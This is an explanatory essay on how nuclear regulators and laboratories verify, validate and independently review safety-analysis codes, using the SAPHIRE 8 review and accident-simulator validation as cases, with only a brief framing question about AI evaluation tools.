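# Independent review of safety-analysis software before licensing, and whether it could be applied to AI evaluation tools

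## Safety-analysis software and the checks it needs

Safety-analysis codes are computer programs that engineers use to show that a facility meets its safety limits. Nuclear power relies on them heavily because a regulator deciding whether a company may build or run a reactor cannot observe the accidents that matter most and has to work from calculated ones. An error in the program can become part of the basis for the licence, so nuclear regulators and operators check the software as well as the reactor, and they give part of that checking to people who did not help write it. Companies that build advanced AI systems now similarly depend on automated tests to judge what a system can do before they release it. Whether independent review of the nuclear kind could work for those tests is an open question, and the answer depends on exactly what nuclear reviewers examine.

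### What a licensing decision rests on

A licensing decision is a regulator's ruling on whether an operator may build, run or modify a facility. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this decision. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006), a notice announcing guide 1.203 on methods of accident analysis, lists what federal rules require of an application. The applicant must analyse whether the plant's structures, systems and components can prevent accidents and limit the consequences of those that happen. It must evaluate the emergency cooling system for a loss-of-coolant accident, in which the reactor loses the water that carries its heat away. It must also derive the plant's operating limits from the same analysis.

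Britain imposes much the same requirements through conditions attached to each nuclear site licence. An operator needs adequate documentation before it installs new plant or modifies existing plant. It also needs a safety case, the written argument that the facility is safe. The operating limits are derived from the safety case. The British regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to *Assurance of validity of data and models*, ONR's guide for its inspectors since April 2026, the safety case for a complex facility is likely to depend on calculations. In both countries, therefore, calculations support the request for permission and set the limits within which the operator must work for years afterwards.

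The developer of the code may be a reactor vendor, a national laboratory or a software company. The applicant uses the code to argue its case, but may not have written any of it. When the code comes from outside, ONR accepts that the developer controls the code's quality assurance, and that the applicant may not have access to the training records of the analysts it hired. The applicant is still responsible for how it uses the results, and must carry out its own checks on the supplier. The regulator then reviews the case. If it lacks the skills or tools, it can hire a technical support organisation, an expert body that reviews the documents or runs its own analysis. ONR describes this as common practice for new reactor designs.

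These roles can overlap. The NRC pays for SAPHIRE, a widely used program for estimating accident risk, and Idaho National Laboratory develops and tests it. *Overview of the SAPHIRE Probabilistic Risk Analysis Software* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2016) lists NRC staff, national laboratories, private firms and foreign organisations among the program's users. A regulator can therefore both fund a code and rely on it, so whether a reviewer is independent of the applicant is a separate question from whether the reviewer is independent of the developer.

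Safety analysis relies on calculation mostly because nobody can break the main coolant pipe of a commercial reactor to see what happens. Experimenters have come fairly close at smaller scale. *Verification and Validation Strategy for LWRS Tools* (Stoots, Larson and colleagues, 2012) describes the Loss of Fluid Test facility in Idaho, a real 55-megawatt reactor used between 1976 and 1985 to represent a commercial one of 1,000 megawatts. Another Idaho rig, Semiscale, had no nuclear fuel and heated its simulated core with at most 2 megawatts of electricity. According to ONR's *Validation of computer codes and calculation methods* (2024), the predecessor of the current British guide, tests that let most of the important processes interact are usually small because of cost and complexity. Analysts therefore need a computer code to extrapolate results from 55 megawatts to 1,000. The experimental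 data are even more uncertain for accidents in which the core melts.

### Two families of code

Regulators want the safety of a nuclear plant analysed in two ways. Deterministic analysis starts from a particular mishap and predicts how the plant responds. Probabilistic analysis estimates how often mishaps turn into accidents and how bad the accidents are. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Accident Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2002) treats the two as complementary. Each has its own kind of software.

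The software for deterministic analysis is a simulator. The analyst gives it a description of the plant and a set of assumptions about the event, such as which pipe breaks, which pumps start and what the operators do. The analyst also divides the plant into cells, a step called nodalisation, and the code solves equations for the physical processes in those cells as the event unfolds. Some processes are too complicated to derive from first principles, so the code uses empirical correlations, which are formulas fitted to measurements that hold only over a certain range of conditions. The code records how quantities such as core power, the pressure in the containment building, and the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel change over time. The regulator is concerned with the safety margin, which is the gap between the worst value the code predicts for a quantity and the safety limit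 for that quantity.

The reliability of a safety margin depends on the assumptions behind it, and there are two approaches to choosing them. A conservative analysis uses pessimistic values throughout, so that real conditions should be less severe than calculated. This takes fairly little effort, but ONR warns that combining many pessimistic assumptions can produce grossly unrealistic results. A best-estimate analysis uses realistic values and then estimates the uncertainty in the result, commonly by running the simulator many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

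In its advice on fluid-dynamics simulations, ONR judged 59 runs sufficient for the usual "95/95" criterion. If T is the temperature that 95 per cent of all possible runs would stay below, any single run stays below T with probability 0.95, and all 59 do so with probability 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 0.0485. The highest of the 59 results therefore has a better than 95 per cent chance of being at or above T, so the analyst can use it as a cautious figure.

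The guarantee holds only if the analyst runs the set once. ONR warns its inspectors that people can repeat this sort of analysis until they get a favourable result. If an analyst runs three separate sets of 59 and reports the one with the lowest maximum, the chance that the reported figure is below T rises from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, even if the code works correctly in all 177 runs.

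Software for probabilistic analysis is called a risk code. It works with logic and probabilities and contains little or no physics of its own. The analyst begins with an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electrical power, and draws an event tree. The tree forks at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path from the first fork to the last is an accident sequence, and some sequences end in damage to the reactor core.

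To get the probability of a failure branch, the analyst builds a fault tree. The tree starts from the failure and works backwards through its causes, which are joined by logic gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together. The lowest level consists of basic events, such as a pump failing to start or an operator missing a step, each with its own probability.

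The code then reduces all this to minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident but would not be if any one failure were removed. It uses the cut sets to calculate the probability of the accident given the initiating event, then multiplies that probability by the initiating event's frequency. If a loss of power occurs once in ten years and leads to core damage two times in a million, it contributes two in ten million per year to the core damage frequency. The NRC's *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8*, the technical reference for that code, divides such studies into three levels. Level 1 stops at core damage, Level 2 continues to containment failure and the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 covers the consequences of the release.

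Regulators use these frequencies directly in their decisions. Under American guidance, as the NRC summarises it, an increase in core damage frequency of roughly one in a million to one in a hundred thousand per year counts as "small" if the plant's total stays below about one in ten thousand per year. Analysts calculate frequencies this low with a risk code, and they cannot check them by counting accidents because no plant operates long enough.

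With either family, the results depend heavily on how the analyst uses the program. Two analysts can take the same simulator, divide the plant into cells differently, choose different built-in correlations and get different temperatures. This variation between competent people running the same code on the same problem is called the user effect. ONR reports that specialists in fluid-dynamics simulation generally agree that the user is one of the main causes of uncertainty. American regulators therefore speak of an evaluation model, which is the code together with the inputs, assumptions and procedures that an applicant uses to analyse one class of accident. The same code with a coarse grid and with a fine grid makes two evaluation models, and a good record for one doesn't automatically transfer to the other. The NRC's review plan recommends approved evaluation models for most events and calls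 for a review when an applicant proposes an unapproved one.

### Verification, validation and acceptance

Nuclear engineers split the issue of whether a code "works" into at least three separate questions, and a code can do well on one and badly on another.

Verification means checking whether the program correctly does what its specification says. ONR's 2024 guide defines it as ensuring that the developers have complied with the model specification and correctly translated the governing physical equations into the code. Someone with the specification, the source code and a set of problems with known answers can do this without any data from a reactor.

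Validation tests whether a code's results match reality well enough for the intended use. ONR defines it as testing the whole code after development and before application, by comparing its results with "data from experiments or other trusted sources". Because validity depends on the intended use, a code is valid only for certain accidents in certain plants, over a range of conditions that somebody has to write down.

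ONR dropped its section of formal definitions when it reissued the guide in 2026 under a new title, but it kept the distinction between verification and validation. It now describes verification as typically the more straightforward of the two and as internal to the method's development, and directs most of its own effort at validation. That seems a reasonable use of a limited number of inspectors, but it assumes that somebody else has done the verification properly, which can't be taken for granted. *Verification and Validation of the SAPHIRE Version 4.0 PRA Software Package* reports tests that Bolander, Calley and colleagues ran on an early version of the NRC's risk code in the 1990s. Among other faults, they found that a user who asked for a multiple of a standard statistical distribution got the plain distribution instead.

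The third question is acceptance, meaning whether a regulator will let an applicant rely on the code for a stated purpose, usually with conditions. Acceptance does not follow automatically from the other two. Stoots and colleagues quote a definition from aerospace engineering in which validation determines "the degree to which a model is an accurate representation of the real world". That definition doesn't set a pass mark, so somebody must decide how accurate is accurate enough. Stoots and colleagues say the plant owners decide when the code is used for business decisions, and the NRC decides when it is used in licensing.

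Regulators use this power in different ways. The NRC approves evaluation models, and it let earlier approvals stand when it issued guide 1.203. ONR says it does not "approve" calculation methods and instead assesses each application of a method on its own merits. In both systems, the decision applies to a particular use of the code.

Software can pass two of the three checks and still fail the other. Suppose a simulator's programmers have implemented every equation correctly, but one equation is a correlation fitted to slow steam flow, and an applicant uses the simulator for an accident with fast steam flow. Verification would not reveal the problem, because the code matches its specification. Numerical benchmarks, which are mathematical problems with established solutions, would not reveal it either. ONR notes that they test how well a code solves its equations and show little about whether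 those equations describe the plant. Only a comparison with measurements at high flow would expose the problem.

A code can contain a programming mistake and still agree closely with experiments. This can happen through tuning, in which the analyst recalculates the same test with adjusted inputs until the agreement is as good as possible. These adjustments can compensate for a coding error along with other errors. ONR therefore excludes from validation any experiment used for tuning and demands calculations for a range of different facilities, since there is no reason to expect a compensation that works in one test rig to work in another. A mistake can also go unnoticed because it is in a part of the program that the experiments never exercised. Agreement with data is evidence only about the conditions the data cover, so a reviewer who wants to know about other conditions has to examine the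 code itself.

Regulators judge the risk of relying on a code, and the code's quality is one factor in that judgement. A code that passes both tests may still be rejected because the applicant wants to use it for a reactor outside its validated range, or can't show where the input data came from. Regulators also accept some analyses with little validation. For accidents that melt the core, the experiments are so large and exotic that a single company can't be expected to perform them, and ONR allows for this. Its inspectors weigh the time, trouble and money that further evidence would take against the confidence it would add. They also consider how much the safety case depends on the calculation, and whether the applicant has used pessimistic assumptions to make up for what it doesn't know.

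### A worked example with two cut sets

For a small system, a risk code's calculation can be done by hand. Suppose a reactor has two cooling-water lines. The standby line fails as a unit (A). The main line has a pump and a valve, and it fails if either the pump (B) or the valve (C) fails. The plant loses cooling when both lines fail, so the accident has two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {A, C}. Assume that the three failures are independent and each has probability p.

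A must happen, with probability p, and so must at least one of B and C, with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Multiplying these gives the exact answer, 2p² − p³, which is 0.375 when p is 0.5.

A real model is far too big for this treatment. The pilot model in Han (2024), *A hybrid approach of partially applying BDD for seismic PSA quantification*, has 3,165 basic events and 3,807 gates. A binary decision diagram gives an exact result by splitting the problem event by event into cases that cannot overlap, but it cannot solve the large fault trees of a whole nuclear plant. The usual procedure is to find the minimal cut sets, discard the unimportant ones, and combine the rest with an approximation.

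Two approximations are standard. The first, the rare-event approximation, adds the probabilities of the cut sets. In the example, each cut set has probability p², so the sum is 2p². When p is 0.5, the sum is 0.5, which is a third too high. It is too high because both cut sets occur when A, B and C all fail, so the sum counts the same accident twice.

The second approximation, the min-cut upper bound, treats the cut sets as independent when calculating the probability that at least one occurs, which gives 1 − (1 − p²)². With p at 0.5 the result is 0.4375, which is closer to the true value but still too high. The cut sets aren't independent, because both contain A. Once A has failed, each is more likely, so they occur together more often than the formula assumes. *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026) proves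 that, in general, a shared event makes the overlap larger than the upper bound allows for, so the bound overstates the total.

| Probability of each failure | Exact answer | Sum of cut sets | Min-cut upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001999 | 0.000002 | 0.000001999999 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.0199 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 1.62 | 0.9639 |

At 0.001, the three methods agree to within 0.05%, so the exact calculation is unnecessary. At 0.9, however, the sum is greater than 1 and therefore can't be a probability.

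The min-cut upper bound is conservative for cut sets made up only of failures, but it can fall below the true value when the list also contains components that must work. Suppose an analyst rewrites the two cut sets so that they can't overlap: A and B fail, or A and C fail while B works. With p at 0.5, these have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to the exact value of 0.375. Applying the min-cut upper bound to the rewritten list gives about 0.344. Han warns about this for his own method, which produces lists of this kind.

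Most of a nuclear risk model falls in the top row of the table, because pumps and valves seldom fail on demand. The approximations work well for accidents that begin inside the plant, but less well for strong earthquakes, which shake every component at once. As the ground motion increases, the probability that a given component fails approaches 1. According to Han, the problem arises at failure probabilities above about 0.1. Lim (2021), in *A Simple Approach to Calculate CDF with Non-rare Events*, found that methods based on the rare-event approximation significantly overestimate core damage frequency in the industry's earthquake models.

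Han's pilot study indicates how large the effect can be. He modelled an earthquake with a peak ground acceleration of about 1.2 times gravity and calculated the probability of each accident sequence, with exact treatment for the small early branches and the usual approximations for the others. He then compared the results with a billion random trials. One sequence came out 4.8 times too high, but this figure is among the least certain in the study because the sequence was so rare that the trials estimated its probability only to within about 60 per cent. Han's improved method did give a value close to that of the trials. Another sequence, measured more precisely, was 2.7 times too high. At half the ground acceleration, where component failure probabilities were around 0.04 or less, the worst overestimate was 18 per cent.

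Bäckström and colleagues are not very worried about overestimating the total. If the chance of core damage after a severe earthquake is 0.8 or more, a slightly inflated estimate changes little, and such earthquakes should be rare enough not to dominate the plant's overall risk. Han's total was only 1 per cent too high, which supports this view, although he had solved the dominant sequences exactly. The numbers that engineers use to choose between improvements are more vulnerable to error. Two of Han's sequences had nearly equal probabilities in the random trials, 0.0039 and 0.0035. The approximations turned these into 0.0104 and 0.0052, and an engineer with a limited budget would have concluded that the first deserved twice the attention. An inflated total can also matter near a threshold, since a plant with a true core damage frequency of 0.00008 per year would appear to exceed the American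 threshold of one in ten thousand if its calculated total were a third too high.

Software can reduce this error considerably. Smith and colleagues describe an option now in SAPHIRE that solves the most important cut sets exactly, applies the upper bound only to the others, and reports the size of the overestimate. This improves the arithmetic but does not check whether the analyst drew the right tree.

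In the earlier example of two cooling lines, each failure has a probability of 0.001 and the accident has a probability of about two in a million. If both lines run through the same room and a fire there would disable both, the fire is a minimal cut set by itself. If the fire has a probability of one in a hundred thousand, a hundred times smaller than that of any component failure in the model, the probability of the accident rises to about twelve in a million. Leaving out the fire therefore makes the answer six times too low, a much larger error than the 0.05 per cent overestimate from the crudest of the approximations.

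No test of the solver would reveal the omission. The code would correctly find and combine both cut sets in the logic it was given, and its result would match a hand calculation. Risk codes do help with shared causes of failure. SAPHIRE, for example, automatically adjusts the probability of a common-cause event when one of the components involved has failed, but only if the analyst has included that event in the model. To notice that the event is missing, a reviewer has to know the plant, or walk through it, and find that the two pipes share a room.

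Simulators have the same weakness, except that the neglected item is a physical process rather than a fire. Engineers try to guard against this by having specialists list and rank the processes that matter in each phase of an accident, before anyone decides which experiments the code must match. The list is only as complete as the specialists' knowledge, so ONR has its inspectors consider who the specialists were. It advises that deep expertise in a niche subject may matter as much as a broad range of backgrounds, or more.

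## Independent design review of a risk code

A programmer who has misread an equation is likely to misread it again while checking the code, so safety standards call for reviewers who did not do the original work. The standards differ on how independent those reviewers must be. SAPHIRE, the NRC's risk code, is a useful test case because the team that reviewed version 8 in 2009 and 2010 published its pass and fail marks for each stage.

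### Degrees of independence

IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verifying and validating software, divides independence into three parts. Reviewers have technical independence if they took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They have managerial independence if their organisation is separate from the developer's, decides for itself what to examine and how, and can report a fault without the developer's permission. They have financial independence if someone outside the development organisation controls the review's budget, so the developer can't cut the review short by spending the money elsewhere.

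A review may have one of these without the others. The standard's range runs from review by a separate organisation, which has all three, to internal review, which compromises all three to some degree. In an internal review, the developer uses its own employees, preferably not those who wrote the code. The standard also describes an integrated arrangement, in which outside reviewers work alongside the developers and comment on unfinished drafts. This catches errors while they are easy to fix, but the reviewers may gradually adopt the developers' view of the problem.

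The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* (GSR Part 4) requires an operator to have its safety assessment independently verified before using it or submitting it to the regulator (Requirement 21). The verifiers must be qualified people who did not make the assessment, but they may work for the same employer. The regulator then carries out its own review, which the operator cannot count as the independent verification.

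Requirement 21 applies to operators and covers their whole safety assessment, including the code. It only partly covers SAPHIRE because the regulator, the NRC, is one of the code's main users. For example, the NRC runs SAPHIRE to judge how much a fault found by its inspectors has increased the risk at a plant. That decision relies on the NRC's own analysis rather than an applicant's, so the NRC needs rules for checking its own software.

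### The guideline and the traceability matrix

Those rules are in a 1993 guideline, *Software Quality Assurance Program and Guidelines*, usually cited as NUREG/BR-0167. It requires a developer to document each stage of the work, including the project plan, requirements, design, tests and users' manual, and it requires checks on what each stage produces. SAPHIRE belongs to Level 1, the guideline's most demanding class, which is for technical software used in safety decisions.

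IEEE 1012 also has a scale, but it runs in the opposite direction, with 1 as the lowest level. According to the NRC's quality-assurance manual for SAPHIRE 8, the code has an integrity level of 1 under that standard. The scale combines the consequence of an error with the likelihood of the conditions that would produce it. A risk code doesn't operate a reactor, and an error in it can do harm only if an analyst uses the result and it affects a decision, which may explain the low rating. IEEE 1012 expects full independence only at its highest level, so the NRC could choose a looser arrangement for SAPHIRE and still follow both documents.

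Much of the review depended on a table called the requirements traceability matrix. Each row lists a requirement, such as "the program shall calculate the min-cut upper bound", then the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. If the last cell is empty, no test checks that requirement. Reviewers can also read the table from the design back to the requirements to find features that nobody asked for. The matrix works only if every requirement has its own label and can be tested. Under the guideline, an untestable statement does not count as a requirement.

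The reviewers turned the guideline into checklists, using IEEE 1012 as a secondary reference. They assessed each document against its checklist, reported the failures, and in several cases assessed a revised version a few months later. Idaho National Laboratory's *Independent Verification and Validation SAPHIRE Version 8 Final Report* (2010) contains these assessments and the final test results.

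### The review stage by stage

The review began only after the laboratory's programmers had started writing version 8 of SAPHIRE, and the project was short of documentation. According to the NRC's manual, early versions had followed stricter software guidance in some respects, which took a lot of time and labour. For versions 6 and 7, the laboratory relied on automated tests and put less effort into formal documents. It reversed that policy for version 8, and many of the documents the reviewers examined were new.

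The reviewers began with the plans. In October 2009 the project plan failed 11 of 39 criteria. A revised plan failed 4 of 38 in December, and a further revision passed all 38 in March 2010. Many of the failures were minor, and some of the comments were about wording. A more substantive comment was that the plan did not require the developers to send the NRC an updated copy with their monthly reports, so the NRC's project manager might not learn that the plan had changed. The reviewers also noted that development had started before the plan existed. They pointed out that a plan is supposed to describe future work, but they accepted the finished work.

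The reviewers found few problems with two other plans. The configuration management plan, which governs how the team tracks versions and changes, failed 2 of 12 criteria in October 2009 and none in February 2010. The quality assurance plan passed its first review. Risk management, which covers technical, cost and schedule risks to the project, passed all three of its criteria, although the same report recommended that the team develop a risk management and mitigation plan. The guideline lists a mitigation plan among the expected activities, so these marks look lenient.

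The requirements did far worse, failing 20 of 21 criteria in September 2009. Idaho National Laboratory's *Independent Verification and Validation of SAPHIRE 8 Software Requirements* (2009) attributes this mainly to the lack of a single document containing them all. Some were in the team's own verification plan, and others were in several revisions of the contract forms the NRC used to order the work. The written requirements were also hard to count because they were unlabeled and embedded in paragraphs. The reviewers had to assume that any sentence containing "shall" or "will" was a requirement, along with some that contained only "is" or "are".

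The team's list of requirements omitted some important functions. One contract form called for a module to generate accident sequences automatically for fires, floods and earthquakes. Another called for SAPHIRE to calculate human error probabilities itself, because analysts were working them out on separate worksheets and copying the results into the program by hand. The program might still have performed both functions correctly, but nobody could have used the list to check. By March 2010 the number of failed criteria had fallen to 6 of 21, all because some requirements still had no labels of their own.

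The design documents improved similarly, failing 13 of 15 criteria in October 2009 and 4 of 15 in March 2010. The second review, Idaho National Laboratory's *Independent Verification and Validation of SAPHIRE 8 Software Design and Interface Design* (2010), describes what was still missing. One section, on project controls, contained no design information. Another covered a function that was still at the concept stage. The traceability matrix did not link the parts of the design to the requirements, and some cells that should have named tests contained "None" or "To be determined". The review also lists many small corrections, mostly for misnumbered figures and grammatical errors.

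The design review checklist called for a data dictionary, a reference list of the quantities the code uses and computes. The team's dictionary described only the database tables and left out everything the code computes. The reviewers still passed this item because a dictionary existed, and recommended that the team add the missing content.

The reviewers examined the code itself less closely. SAPHIRE's programmers wrote it in Modula-2 and Delphi, and the reviewers spot-checked whether the source files followed the team's conventions for naming and layout. The common faults were in headers, comments and indentation. According to Idaho National Laboratory's final report, more rigorous reviews might be possible if schedule and budget allowed. The reviewers also used five commercial analysis tools. One searched the source code for likely mistakes, and the others monitored the program as it ran,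 recording which lines it executed, how it used memory, where it spent its time and whether parts of it could block one another. The attachments contain the tools' output, but the report's summaries of findings and recommendations don't use it.

### The acceptance tests

The test plans passed at the first attempt, with no failures on the 3 criteria for the system test plan or the 17 for the acceptance test plan. The reviewers then ran the developers' automated test suite and added 13 manual tests. In the automated tests, a script opens a model, clicks through the menus and requests a calculation as an analyst would, then compares the result with a stored answer. Many of the models represent real American plants. Judging by the names of the result files, the tests ran on 26 April 2010, and the laboratory issued its final report that month.

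Most tests passed. Among the first 90, however, five failed that should have passed:

- Test 79 checked a multiple-pass method of solving a model.
- Test 81 checked minimum and maximum cases on a demonstration model, and all 13 of its parts failed.
- Test 86 gathered the end states of accident sequences in a model with several phases.
- Test 87 covered the large early release frequency, the rate of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get away.
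- Test 88 created an event tree and a fault tree in a new project.

None of these looks trivial, because building trees is the basic work of a risk code and regulators use the large early release frequency.

The test plan also included tests that the team expected to fail. Test 66 gives the suite a deliberately wrong comparison to check that it can report a mismatch, which is good practice. Tests 8 to 11 are harder to justify. They simulate four kinds of loss of outside electrical power, and the plan listed all four as expected failures for ten plant models. All 40 failed, and the attachment doesn't explain why. The stored answers may have been out of date, but a test that always fails cannot reveal a new error, and losing outside power is among the most important events a risk model has to handle. A later test of a power loss at one plant, Oyster Creek, passed.

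The draft users' manual failed 3 of 5 criteria in March 2010. Under the guideline, such a manual should describe the software's limitations and the errors a user may encounter. A weak manual is a safety problem because of the user effect.

| Subject of review | Criteria failed at first review | Criteria failed at last review |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan | 11 of 39 | 0 of 38 |
| Risk management | 0 of 3 | one review only |
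| Configuration management plan | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Requirements | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Design | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| System test plan | 0 of 3 | one review only |
| Acceptance test plan | 0 of 17 | one review only |
| Users' manual | 3 of 5 | one review only |

In the table's latest marks for each subject, 13 of 114 criteria were still open. All 13 concerned the documents that describe what the program should do (the requirements), how it does it (the design) and how to use it (the users' manual).

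### What kind of independence this was

The reviewers worked for Idaho National Laboratory, whose role in the project the NRC describes as "software developer and tester". The laboratory's final report describes the review team as "technically and managerially separate" from the organisation that developed the code and counts this as a best practice, but it does not claim that the team was financially separate.

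The technical claim is plausible, but the reviewers built a traceability matrix themselves from the contract forms, because they couldn't check the developers' matrix without a complete list of requirements. In their reports on the requirements and on the design, they concede that this could call their "independence" into question. The executive summary of the final report includes the account of the matrix but omits the concession.

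By building the matrix, the reviewers formed their own understanding of what the program had to do, as technical independence requires. But they delivered the matrix, which they had intended only for their own evaluation, to the laboratory's project manager as evidence. They also told the developers how to label the requirements and gave sample codes for each type. On 20 April 2010 the developers produced a new matrix with requirements sorted into those types, and the reviewers noted the improvement. Although the types came from the NRC's guideline, reviewers who help to design a document are less likely to notice its faults.

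Managerial independence is more doubtful. According to the NRC's manual, the reviewers gave their status, interim and final reports to the development team. The NRC also received the results as sponsor, so the developers could not easily have suppressed them. But the reviewers' list of contacts included only the project manager, the quality assurance lead and the support manager for SAPHIRE 8, and no NRC analyst who would have to rely on the code.

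The review reports carry the project number N6423, the same job code the NRC used to pay for the beta and final versions of the program. The review and the development therefore drew on the same contract. This doesn't prove that the developers controlled the reviewers' budget, because the NRC was paying for both. In IEEE 1012's terms, the arrangement was closest to an internal review, with the rapid feedback of an integrated one.

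An outside organisation might have been tougher, but a team that wanted to please its colleagues would hardly have failed them on 20 of 21 criteria. Working so closely together is more likely to have skewed what the reviewers chose to examine. They spent most of their effort checking whether documents were complete, where colleagues could fix any gaps in a few months, and comparatively little checking whether the calculations were correct.

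Other reviews made up for some of this. Experienced risk analysts tried beta versions before release, and the NRC audits the project against its guideline. The NRC also held a peer review for the first release, but it was internal. The NRC sponsored the code, paid for its review, audited it and was among its main users.

### A favourable finding with open failures

The final report concluded overall that the developers were following "all actions necessary to provide adequate confidence" that SAPHIRE 8 conformed to its technical requirements. However, it called the traceability of requirements the greatest concern and recorded that the traceability matrix had failed most of its criteria.

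The two can be partly reconciled. The favourable sentence describes the development team's conduct and doesn't claim that the program was finished or correct. The team was fixing problems quickly, and the new matrix of 20 April came after the March reviews that produced the last marks. Even then, the developers were still adding test identifiers. Version 8 had not yet been released either. The NRC's manual requires the whole automated suite to succeed before an official release, so if the laboratory followed that rule, it had to resolve the five unexpected failures first.

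Even so, "all actions necessary" is too strong, because a team cannot show that software meets its requirements while it is still working out which test goes with which requirement. The sentence is defensible if it means only that the work was on the right track, but it would have misled someone deciding whether to use version 8 in April 2010. That person would have learned more from the 13 open criteria and the five failed tests.

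The review did not have to end in a decision, which was part of the problem. The NRC, not the review team, authorised releases, and the final report does not list any items that the developers must resolve before a release.

The US Department of Energy had faced the same combination a few years earlier. It keeps a "toolbox" of codes for safety analysis at its nuclear sites, and it had reviewers compare each code with a set of software-quality requirements and record the gaps. One of the codes was MACCS2, which estimates the radiation doses and other consequences when radioactive material escapes into the air. The department's 2004 gap analysis concluded that MACCS2 did what its users needed, but recommended better documentation and regular training. MACCS2's record of use gave that conclusion some support, and a new version of SAPHIRE had no such record. The department also gave users guidance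 on how to apply MACCS2 and on the code's limits.

ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, takes a code through five phases, from planning to approval or rejection. This has an advantage over the SAPHIRE review because someone must decide whether any unresolved failures are acceptable or are grounds for rejecting the code. Some countries give this kind of decision to a state expert body, which is more independent of the developer than another team in the same laboratory can be.

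### What reading the documents can detect

A documentation review is good at finding what is missing or unfinished. In March 2010 the design reviewers noted that the sections on end states and general analysis described work still in development. In April, test 86, on gathering end states, failed, as did tests 81 and 87, which both involve general analysis. The reports don't connect the failures to those sections, and the overlap may be partly chance, since an earlier test of general analysis passed. But it suggests that unfinished documentation can be a fair sign of unfinished code, and reading the documentation takes much less work than finding the fault by testing.

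Reading for completeness is much less likely to find mistakes in the mathematics. In one correction from the design review, Idaho National Laboratory's reviewers reported that the section on common-cause failures referred to an equation they couldn't find. That was useful, but it didn't show whether SAPHIRE adjusted the probabilities correctly. Checking that takes someone who can derive the adjustment independently and compare the result with the program's. The mishandled distribution that Bolander and colleagues had found in version 4 was a mathematical error of this sort, since a document could have described that option perfectly while the program ignored it.

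The acceptance tests mostly check the program's output for consistency. According to the NRC's manual, they ensure that the same model gives the same results from one release to the next. A successful run does not prove that the code is correct, although the manual claims it does. If a stored answer is wrong, a program that repeats the error will still match it. The procedure guards against this by requiring validated answers for each new test. Changes to the program rarely alter an accepted result, but when one does, an expert has to clear the new answer and the team has to record the reason. The protection therefore depends on how well the person checked the answer. None of these checks can show whether an analyst's model has left out a fire in a shared room, so peer reviewers of the plant model have to find that kind of omission.

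A program can also have a complete traceability matrix and still contain an error. Suppose the requirement is the min-cut upper bound, and a programmer mistakenly codes the plain sum of the cut set probabilities. The matrix row is complete because it lists a requirement, a matching piece of design and a test. If the test uses the two cooling lines described earlier with failure probabilities of 0.001, the correct formula gives 0.000001999999 and the wrong one gives 0.000002, so both pass a comparison to four significant figures. With failure probabilities of 0.5, the correct answer would be 0.4375 and the program would return 0.5, so the same comparison would expose the mistake. A reviewer who only confirms that the test exists would approve it with either set of probabilities.

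## Validating accident-simulation codes against experiments

Accident simulators predict physical quantities such as temperatures and pressures, so reviewers can compare the results with measurements. The NRC's guide 1.203 describes one acceptable way to do this. The developer states the purpose of the analysis and the quantity that matters, ranks the physical phenomena that affect it, assembles test data, builds the evaluation model, and then judges whether the model is adequate. The NRC wrote the guide for developers. At the same time, it issued a companion for its own reviewers, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), which lists the evidence an applicant has to supply.

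### From a temperature limit to a ranked list

After a pipe breaks in a loss-of-coolant accident, the nuclear reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. If enough water escapes to uncover the core, the fuel rods heat up. A thin metal tube, called the cladding, encloses the fuel in each rod. American rules limit the calculated peak cladding temperature to 2,200°F (about 1,204°C), according to the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989). The rules also limit how much of the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen the accident may generate, and require the core to keep a shape that water can cool.

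The NRC calls a quantity like the peak cladding temperature a figure of merit. The rest of the process depends on it, because a phenomenon matters only to the extent that it changes that quantity.

*System Level Phenomena Observed in the Westinghouse Full Spectrum LOCA Methodology* (Shockling, Frepoli and Ohkawa, 2011) describes these first steps for a method the reactor vendor Westinghouse developed to cover breaks of every size. The paper divides the accident into periods because the important phenomena change during it.

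In a small break, the pressure first drops quickly, which triggers the shutdown and starts the emergency pumps. Decay heat ranks high in this period, as does critical flow, the maximum rate at which fluid can escape through the break however low the pressure outside. For the next several hundred seconds, the steam generators carry heat away while the system drains from the top.

Steam then collects in the upper parts of the system. It is trapped there by water in the loop seals, which are U-shaped bends in the pipework that work like the trap under a sink. The steam can push the water level down into the core before it clears the water from the bend and escapes through the break. The developer has to predict how steam and water separate into layers in the bend and how strongly the steam drags the water along, because these determine when the bend clears. After that, the remaining water boils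 off, and the water level in the core matters most until emergency water refills the vessel.

Westinghouse's specialists gave each process one of four ranks for each period. Accurate modelling is crucial for high-ranked processes. Medium-ranked processes should affect the result less, but the code must still model them in enough detail for an accurate simulation. The code must also account for low-ranked processes, though errors in modelling them are unlikely to matter much. The developer can ignore processes in the fourth rank.

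The ranking determines how much scrutiny each part of the code receives. The NRC expects a relatively accurate model and a detailed assessment for an important phenomenon and tolerates more uncertainty for a minor one. If the specialists rank a phenomenon too low, the code may contain a crude model of it that nobody tests closely.

*Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) criticises the process for leaving human judgements implicit, which makes validation less transparent. It argues that although the measurements are objective, people decide how to rank the phenomena, which data apply and how to measure agreement. It favours a framework that openly treats assessing a code's credibility as a decision.

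The criticism seems fair, although outsiders can review a ranking. The NRC reviewed Westinghouse's earlier ranking for large breaks, and independent peers reviewed its ranking for small breaks. A developer can also vary a low-ranked process in the code and check whether the peak temperature changes. That test can correct a bad ranking, but it can't reveal a process that the code leaves out.

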